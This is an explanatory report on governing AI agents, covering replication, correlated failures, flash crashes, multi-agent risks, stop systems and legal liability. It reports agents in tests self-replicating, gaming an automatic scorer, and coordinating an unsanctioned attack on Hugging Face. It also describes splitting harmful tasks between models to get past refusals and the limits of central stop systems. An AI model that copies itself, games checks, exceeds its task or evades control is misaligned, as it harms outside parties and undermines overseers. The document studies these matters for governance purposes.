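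In the test behind those scores, Claude and GPT installed Qwen, an open-weight model, because they can't reach their own weights, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. A successful run therefore produced a different agent with the same task. Anthropic could switch off the Claude that started it, but this would have no effect on the Qwen agent.

Small models would be easier to move. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of replication on cheap household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To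 Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

They think such a replicator would spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but would have no central point that anyone could shut off. If the number of copies doubled every three days, removing 90% of them would set it back by only about ten days. Defenders would have to remove copies faster than new ones appeared, or fix the weaknesses that let them spread. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems and prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

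*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies reviewed point in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication, and covers models only up to mid-2025. The 2026 tests are strong evidence that models can complete the sequence under easy conditions, but they don't resolve the reviewers' main complaint that no study resembles real deployment closely enough. The reviewers accept that this may never change for the most dangerous abilities, since a responsible researcher can't release a self-copying agent to see how far it gets.

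### One test and one repair for many copies

Copying also makes some parts of governance easier. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 representative tasks in a row without a failure. A thousand workshops that use the same agent could share the cost of one test, while a company with a thousand clerks would have to test each of them. The workshops could also pool their experience. A failure that one workshop sees once in three years might occur every day somewhere among the thousand, so the provider could find the cause and repair every hosted copy that night, faster than any training course could improve a thousand clerks.

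Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a related argument about decisions such as hiring. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture, but the two now doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to face rejection everywhere. They also observe that a designer can combine many algorithms into one for everybody to use, and that the combination can perform at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. Diversity inside a shared system can therefore replace some of the diversity between systems. With language models, the gain will probably be smaller than one would hope because they share so many errors, and any failure of the combination still affects everyone who uses it.

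Hosted agents do have these advantages, but a shared test covers only what the copies have in common, which excludes the furniture maker's instructions, its bank permissions and the notes its agent has saved. Pooling experience also requires someone to collect reports from all the workshops, because a model provider often sees only separate requests and may never learn that a payment went to a fraudster. A faulty repair also spreads as fast as a good one. A provider can reduce that danger by updating a few dozen agents first and waiting to see what they do, but this leaves the others with the known fault for a few more days.

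## Many agents acting at speed

So far, each of the thousand workshops' payment agents has dealt only with its own invoices. But the agents share banks, mail servers and suppliers, and more and more of the messages they receive may come from other agents. Large numbers of agents can overwhelm institutions designed around human effort, or act too fast for anyone to respond. They can also react to one another and produce results that nobody set any of them to produce. These problems need different remedies. Hiring a second clerk helps with a backlog of invoices, but not with a market that collapses in seconds.

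### More work than people can handle

Many institutions never needed a formal limit on how much people used them, because the effort involved kept use down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Few people would make that many phone calls. If thousands of diners had such an assistant, restaurants could infer almost nothing from their reservations about who was coming.

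Computer security has relied on a similar limit. A forgotten key could go unnoticed for years because finding it took a skilled person's time. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are combining agent software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that these agents exploit familiar weaknesses. They work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run.

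The people who repair software also face more work. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Horne added that AI helps people fix vulnerabilities faster as well as find them, but every organisation that uses the software still has to install the fixes.

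The NCSC didn't publish a count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of vulnerabilities. The agency says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the attacks are currently easy to detect. Much of the problem is therefore overdue maintenance, which defenders can do without any new rules for agents.

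### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets provide the best-documented case of software acting faster than people could respond. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it almost as quickly. The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

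Traders were already nervous that afternoon when a fund company decided to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
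| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price of the futures falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency trading firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic control at the futures exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to recover |
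| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency traders use software that buys and sells within fractions of a second. They bought many of the contracts the program was selling and quickly resold them, often to one another, which increased the trading volume. The program sold faster in response to the higher volume.

A simplified calculation shows how this could get out of hand. Let *B* be the volume from everyone else in a minute, and suppose traders resell each contract from the program *k* times within that minute. Total volume in minute *t* is then:

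V(t) = B + 0.09(1 + k) × V(t − 1)

If nobody resells the contracts, volume settles about 10% above *B*. If traders resell each one five times, it settles at a little over twice *B*. If they resell each one eleven times, the multiplier is 1.08, so volume grows every minute until the program runs out of contracts. The same rule can therefore be harmless in one market and cause runaway growth in another, depending on how other traders' software responds. This time the company sold its contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas it had previously taken more than five hours to sell a similar number.

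The damage spread to individual shares as other firms' systems paused or withdrew. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. During the worst 15 seconds, no trader could have worked out what was happening. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the regulators' staff didn't publish their final findings until 30 September. The exact causes are still disputed. Hammond and colleagues cite later research concluding that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

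The five-second pause worked because it was automatic and gave buyers time to return. But it applied only to the futures, and the stock market never fell the 10% then required to halt all trading. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. A system called "limit up-limit down" began replacing these in 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also lowered the first trigger for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

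### How groups of agents fail

The flash crash was a problem of interaction as well as speed, but interactions can also go wrong slowly. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. One priced the book slightly below its rival, and the other priced it about 27% above. Each round raised both prices by roughly 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $24 million in 53 rounds. Either program would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price.

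Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. **Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. **Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

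To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Two copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the two specialised copies failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The opposite rules made failure likely, so the experiment can't show how often agents would fail on real roads. But each specialised model followed its own country's rule, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

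As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the best models prevented collapse in only 54% of runs. Their evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. This strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to avoid undercutting each other, even if nobody intended it. These systems only set prices, so agents don't have to be general-purpose to interact harmfully.

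They also list seven risk factors, which can lead to any of these failures. The examples here adapt them to businesses that use agents.

| Risk factor | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't | A supplier's agent conceals a late delivery to get paid early |
| Network effects: a small change spreads through connected agents | One agent passes on a false account number and others repeat it |
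| Selection pressures: training or competition favours bad behaviour | Companies buy the negotiating agent that bluffs best |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents' reactions feed on one another | Two pricing agents keep raising their prices |
| Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't withdraw | One agent won't pay before delivery and the other won't ship before payment |
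| Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that its members lack | Agents with narrow skills together carry out a complex fraud |
| Multi-agent security: attackers exploit groups of agents or the links between them | A fraudster takes over one agent and uses it to deceive the rest |

Correlated failure among copies of one model falls under network effects. Emergent agency was the most speculative item in 2025, when Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of advanced agents forming a group with its own goals, but there was a strong candidate seventeen months later.

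### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It intended to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

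METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. The three concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and much of their effort went into defeating this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

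The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent became an organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments to get information for the group, even though doing so could ruin their own chances of passing.

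Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. However, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period studied, and it's unclear how much coordination helped rather than distracted them.

Testing agents individually would have given some warning. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had already found to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested the same way. But knowing that agents are willing to cheat doesn't help much in predicting what happens when they can share their work. Only one of the tens of thousands of agents set up the main channel, so a test of a hundred isolated agents would probably not have included one that would. Once the channel existed, joining in was easy. Of 533 agents that had been using it for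 at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. Connecting the agents evidently made a rare behaviour common, although these 533 had chosen to use the channel and so weren't a random sample.

The scale of the incident also made it hard to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

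Other tests suggest that models from more than one developer carry out unsanctioned attacks. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during a cyber evaluation. The institute knew of no real-world harm. ICAEW, an accountancy body, adds that the testers had switched off protections against misuse and left internet access unrestricted, so such behaviour should be less common in ordinary use.

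Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together, and researchers have started to do so. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, presents a method for auditing groups of cooperating agents for collusion. But testers can't cover every combination. The 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index alone make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three, without counting different settings. Developers would also have to give competitors access to their agents, which they may refuse to do for commercial reasons. Testers can still cover the most likely combinations, starting with many copies of the same agent, since a developer can run that test alone.

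### What agents add to spam and trading software

One could object that software has acted at scale for decades. Spam fills inboxes, and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) overload websites. In 2017, one college student used simple software to send the US telecoms regulator more than 7.7 million comments under invented names. Trading programs are also far faster than today's agents, which usually take seconds per step.

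A company needs the same protection from a million identical requests whether an agent or a script sends them, so volume and speed alone don't make agents harder to govern. But agents are more flexible than scripts. A spam program sends variations on a template, so a filter that learns the template can stop most of it. An agent can write a different message to each supplier, read the replies and try something else when one approach fails. Hammond and colleagues make a similar point about botnets, which can adapt only as far as their fixed strategies or human coordinators allow.

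Agents also reduce the number of skilled people an operation needs. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security specialists, describes a campaign in which a Chinese-backed group used Claude to carry out 80–90% of each operation. People stepped in at only four to six key points per intrusion. If each intrusion used to need a team, the number of teams limited the number of intrusions. That limit is much weaker when one person can make the remaining decisions for several intrusions at once.

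General-purpose agents can also move into areas where nobody expected them. The trading program in 2010 could disrupt a market, but it couldn't attack a software company. OpenAI's agents began with a set test and ended up attacking an outside company. A regulator can set limits for trading software because it knows where that software operates, but it doesn't know where an agent that can use any website will operate.

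Even a group of tool-like systems can be more dangerous than any of its members alone. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a person divided harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refused dangerous requests and a weaker one with fewer restrictions. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. An agent could do the planning instead of a person, which would let someone with much less skill attempt the same thing.

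### Slowing agents down and stopping them

**Rate limits** cap how many actions a user can take in a given time. They restore some of the friction that human effort used to provide, and they work against scripts as well as agents. A restaurant could allow each customer one reservation an evening, and a bank could limit how much the furniture maker's agent sends to new accounts each day. But a limit on each account does little if one person can open a thousand accounts. The restaurant has to know which agents act for the same diner, which requires identification that links an agent to its principal. Strict limits also hurt legitimate users who have a lot to do.

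**Fees** discourage volume without setting a fixed limit. If a service charges one cent per request, someone who makes 50 requests a day pays 50 cents, while a fleet of agents that makes 200,000 requests an hour pays $2,000 an hour. Hammond and colleagues suggest something similar to congestion pricing, in which drivers pay to use crowded roads. Fees work best against low-value uses, such as speculative restaurant bookings. They won't deter a fraudster who expects to steal €4,800 with each successful message, or an attacker who pays with a stolen account.

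**Automatic halts** are the best remedy for events that move too fast for people to stop. Hammond and colleagues propose forcing a system of agents to pause when it crosses a set threshold, or returning the agents to their earlier strategies. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically because they handle every trade made on them, a fall in price is easy to measure, and a short pause does little harm. The internet has no equivalent of an exchange, but some institutions see enough to act. If a thousand workshops' agents suddenly start paying the same new account, each payment may look normal to the workshop that sends it, but the account's bank can see all of them. It could automatically freeze the money until somebody has called a few of the workshops.

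A badly designed halt can make things worse. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them within days, apparently because traders rushed to sell before a halt stopped trading. Agents that know a threshold will trigger a halt might hurry to finish before they reach it.

**Central stop systems** let a developer shut down many agents at once. In November 2026 OpenAI described one in *Control Room*, which covers all the computing jobs in which its research systems run models. OpenAI states that it halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it is designed to stop the models rather than let them continue unsupervised. This is sensible for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and money, but it would be riskier for agents that run a hospital's systems.

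Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the problem. The fleet that takes 200,000 actions an hour would take about 1,900 more before it stopped. In the flash crash, 35 seconds would have been too long, since the worst of the fall in futures took less than half that time. A 35-second delay would have made almost no difference to the Hugging Face attack, which lasted for days. The time needed to notice that attack and decide to act mattered far more, and OpenAI's figure doesn't include it. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research systems, so it can't stop agents that run on downloaded models or on another company's computers.

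A partial stop may also move the activity elsewhere. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but that growth in other models' use offset about 85% of the reduction. Moving work to models that developers consider safer is fine if the danger comes from one model, but it achieves much less if the danger comes from the number of agents or how they interact.

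## Who answers for what an agent does

If nobody stops an agent in time, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose the furniture maker's agent acts on the fraudulent message, changes the timber supplier's bank details and sends €4,800 to the fraudster, who then disappears. The furniture maker probably still owes the supplier, because paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt. The furniture maker has lost €4,800 and wants somebody else to cover it.

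### One payment, five parties

Three other companies had a part in this payment. One developed the model, a software firm built the agent around it, and a third company provided the tool that connects the agent to the bank. The furniture maker let the agent pay up to €10,000 without approval, and the clerk only started the agent. Suppose also that the bank compared the supplier's name with the account holder's, as EU law now requires of banks in the euro area, and found a mismatch, but the tool didn't pass the bank's warning on to the agent.

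| Party | What it could know | What it could have done | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model falls for fraudulent messages in tests | Train the model to resist them and publish the failure rate | Test results, and perhaps the agent's separate requests |
| Agent builder | That the agent can change a supplier's record because of an email | Hold every payment to a changed account by default | Design documents and other customers' complaints |
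| Tool provider | That the bank had sent a warning | Pass the warning on, or block the payment | Records of each tool call |
| Furniture maker (deployer) | Who its suppliers are and how they usually announce changes | Set a lower limit or forbid changes to bank details | The mailbox, the agent's instructions and its permissions |
| Clerk (user) | Very little, unless the agent asked | Call the supplier, if the agent had asked | What appeared on the screen |

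The developer knew about the weakness but didn't know about this supplier. The furniture maker did, but it couldn't test the model properly. The builder and the tool provider could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply, because each needed to make only a small change to ordinary software.

To recover money from the builder, the furniture maker would have to show what the agent read, why it changed the record, and that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the payment. Its own files contain only some of this evidence. Running the agent again may not help, because it might question the invoice the second time.

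Contracts are another obstacle. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asserts in a model bill that developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses with limited ability to test those models. The builder's terms might cap its liability at a few months' subscription fees.

The agent paid this particular invoice without a person deciding to pay it, whereas a person made that decision with the assistant. The number of companies involved isn't new, since tools also have long supply chains.

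### The principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem can arise when one party delegates work to another whose aims or knowledge differ. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economic theory of this problem, and the common law on human agents such as lawyers and company directors, to AI.

An employer can't be sure how competent a job candidate is, and may later struggle to tell how well the employee has worked. Kolt argues that businesses face the same lack of information with AI agents, especially when the goal is hard to measure. The furniture maker can easily see whether its agent pays on time, but not whether it checks the invoices carefully. A payment to a fraudster looks like any other in the accounts until the supplier complains.

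Discretion is another difficulty. In Kolt's example, a user asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't settle which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. The user could specify all of this, but would then lose much of the benefit of delegating.

An agent may also serve someone other than its principal. A builder that earns a commission from a card company could design the payment agent to choose cards even when a bank transfer is cheaper. A human agent in that position would owe the principal a legal duty of loyalty and would have to share important facts.

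The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may work poorly on AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. A clerk checks bank details partly because they could lose their job over a serious mistake. The payment agent has no salary or career, so the company needs to get the same care through training, which the developer mostly controls, or through limits in the software. Suing the agent would be pointless because it owns nothing.

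The argument is less convincing for monitoring. A company can record everything an agent reads, and can give it the same invoice a thousand times to see how often it makes a mistake, neither of which an employer can do with a clerk. The company may end up with far more records than anyone can read, but after an accident an investigator needs only the relevant ones.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

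The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers and operators of machines that learn can't fully do either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do. His argument depends on unpredictability rather than agency, so it applies just as well to a recommender system that keeps learning.

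When it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, people may blame whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had misread the situation.

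The clerk could easily end up in the same position. If the furniture maker had required approval for every payment, and the clerk had approved 300 that day, the log would show the clerk's name beside the fraudulent payment but not that the screen had left out the changed account number. A company could therefore add an approval step that catches almost no bad payments but shifts the blame for them to an employee.

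The usual reply to Matthias is that organisations can be responsible whatever their software does. The law already makes employers pay for many harms that their employees cause at work, including ones no manager could have predicted. An organisation can also be careless without being able to foresee the exact event. The furniture maker could have known that fraudsters send fake bank details, even if it couldn't have predicted which message would deceive its agent.

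Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin develop this reply in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Liability sometimes depends on what a person intended, as in parts of criminal, copyright and free speech law. If AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape liability by using a program where it would otherwise have used a person. Ayres and Balkin would judge the program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and apply those standards to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use it. A court would ask whether the companies behind the payment agent had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and wouldn't need to decide what the agent "meant" by changing the supplier's record.

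This largely solves the problem of compensation. It doesn't settle who deserves moral blame, and it leaves open which organisation should pay.

### A chatbot in court

One widely discussed decision on this question involved a tool-like system. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel, and pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

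In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot and awarded damages of C$650.88, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

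The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was unusually simple. One company ran the chatbot, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot's supplier was also at fault. In the invoice case, the agent's deployer lost the money, so a rule that deployers answer for their software would leave the deployer with the loss.

### Agency law, negligence and product liability

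**Agency law** makes a principal answerable for what an agent does with real or apparent authority. Both sides must agree to the relationship, according to a standard American legal text that Kolt quotes, so software doesn't fit the legal definition of an agent. Courts can reach a similar result by treating software as the means through which a company acts. If the payment agent ordered twice as much timber as it should have, the supplier could probably hold the furniture maker to the order. But this mainly protects outsiders from the deployer and gives the deployer no claim against the builder.

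**Negligence** requires a claimant to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that calling a supplier about new bank details costs €5 of a clerk's time, and that one such message in fifty is fraudulent. The expected loss is 0.02 × €4,800, or €96, so paying without a call is careless.

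The same test can show why the builder should act. Suppose a default that holds payments to changed accounts would cost €40,000 to build, and that each of the thousand workshops using the agent has a 1% chance per year of losing €4,800. Together they expect to lose €48,000 a year, so the default would pay for itself in ten months. No single workshop would build it to save €48 a year. This is a good reason to place at least some liability on the builder. These figures are invented, and a real court would have to estimate the actual ones from evidence the builder holds.

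Under **product liability**, the claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. **Strict liability** can go further and make a party pay for the harm an activity causes even without a defect. This gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court would not think to ask about. It could also make deployers less careful, unless the court reduces their compensation when they are partly at fault.

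| Route | What the claimant must show | Difficulty with the €4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The builder broke a promise | Its terms may cap what it has to pay |
| Agency law | The agent had real or apparent authority | It binds the furniture maker to outsiders and gives it no claim against the builder |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused the loss | Much of the evidence is inside other companies, and courts often limit claims for purely financial loss |
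| Product liability | A defect caused the harm | It usually covers injury and damaged property rather than lost money |
| Strict liability for an activity | The activity caused the harm | Few legal systems apply it to software |

Purely financial loss is a bigger obstacle to product liability claims over agents than this one example suggests. Product liability developed around physical harm, such as explosions, poisonings and crashes, whereas today's agents mostly move money, send messages and change records.

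The Trump administration has made existing liability law central to its approach to AI safety. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider such law more effective than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and there are few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm. A model's behavior also depends on how users deploy it, which makes it harder to hold the developer solely responsible.

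### Europe's new directive and the one it dropped

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, suits agents better than the 1985 directive it replaces. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. If an update within the maker's control caused a defect, the maker usually can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective.

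The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their claims. If a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant documents. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

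None of this would help the furniture maker. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone whose AI assistant deleted years of family photographs might have a case, but the directive excludes purely financial loss, such as savings the assistant sent to a fraudster.

The AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence claims under national law easier for both individuals and companies. In some cases, once a claimant had proved the defendant's fault, courts would have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence, but only about high-risk systems, and the payment agent isn't one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw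 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The idea has since returned. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. Recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible when an agent causes harm during testing, before it goes on sale.

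### California closes one defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses Air Canada's failed argument. Defendants who developed, modified or used AI may not defend themselves by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so the rule applies to chatbots as well as agents (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

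AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable. It leaves in place the existing rule, set out in an analysis by the California Legislature, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

If the furniture maker sued in California, AB 316 would prevent the builder from defending itself by blaming the agent. The builder could still argue that nobody had foreseen this kind of fraud, that the tool provider had lost the bank's warning, or that the furniture maker had set too high a limit. The first argument is close to Matthias's, so AB 316 closes only part of the responsibility gap, and the courts would have to decide whether the builder is liable for fraud that nobody foresaw.

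### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The state's central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The court hasn't ruled on any of the allegations.

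Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court accepts this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack came as a surprise.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

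California's suit avoids some of the hardest questions about liability. It relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's conduct, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It isn't suing for Hugging Face's losses. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

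Evidence can also be hard to get. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. If the allegation is true, a furniture maker with a €4,800 claim would have little hope of getting better evidence than the state did.

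States bring similar claims over tools. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. The legal theories overlap heavily with those for agents. But a chatbot's developer can often point to a user who chose to act on its output, and OpenAI has no such user in the Hugging Face attack.

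### Proposals in Congress

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This would reverse Matthias's argument, since a developer would be liable precisely when its model did something nobody intended.

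Hugging Face is the kind of victim this clause would protect. The furniture maker is a customer and so may not count as a third party. Whether the payment was "unintended" is also debatable, because the company did want its agent to pay invoices. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules.

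Other federal proposals divide responsibility differently:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by agents (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking, under criminal as well as civil law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
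- The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), written for the states, would authorise joint and several liability along the supply chain. A victim could then collect the full amount from any liable company, which would have to recover the others' shares itself. This would spare the furniture maker from working out whether the builder or the tool provider was more at fault. It could also leave the richest company paying for a mistake that was mostly another company's.

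### Identifiers and logs

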